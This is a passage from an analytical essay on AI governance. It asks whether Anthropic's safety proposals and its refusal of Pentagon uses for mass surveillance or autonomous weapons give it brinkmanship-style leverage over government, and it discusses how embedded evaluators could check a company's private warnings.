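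But six weeks is a short delay, and a company may have commercial reasons to avoid releasing a model that criminals could use for hacking. The delay applies to release, so it doesn't show that Anthropic slowed its internal research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had accused the company of racing recklessly towards AI that improves itself.

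The proposals aren't enough to establish a leading developer's motive, because a sincere one would want rules that stop its followers from exploiting its caution, and a cynical one would want the same rules. Its conduct before those rules exist is better evidence. Anthropic has made some sacrifices, but it has also weakened its earlier promise to pause. Its leaders may well be frightened and also glad that the rules would benefit them.

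Neither reading amounts to brinkmanship. Someone who exaggerates a danger to get favourable rules is misusing a warning. It would become a threat in Schelling's sense only if Anthropic made its own work more dangerous until Congress passed the law. So far, Anthropic has offered to make some of that work safer in advance.

### When a government can't do without a company

An AI company could have leverage over a government without threatening a catastrophe, or saying anything at all, because the government needs the company. If officials depend on its models for defence, or count on it to help them stay ahead of China, they may hesitate to punish it. The company may then take more risks because it expects lenient treatment, much as a bank does if it expects a bailout.

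The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that such leverage has limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees at the two companies urged them to resist. If a competitor can supply nearly the same thing, a government loses little by punishing the company that refuses. A developer with a large lead would be harder to replace and could bargain for more.

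A company can't use a released model for brinkmanship if nobody can recall it, because the danger would remain after any concession. The company would have more leverage with a dangerous system that it alone could shut down, but Amodei's proposals would weaken that leverage by giving the government power to intervene earlier.

Private knowledge may be a more practical source of influence. Officials who can't inspect a company's unreleased models have to decide how far to trust its warnings, and the company can emphasize whichever dangers support the rules it prefers. Evaluators embedded in the company could reduce this advantage if they reported to the government as well as the company, because officials could then check a warning before acting on it.
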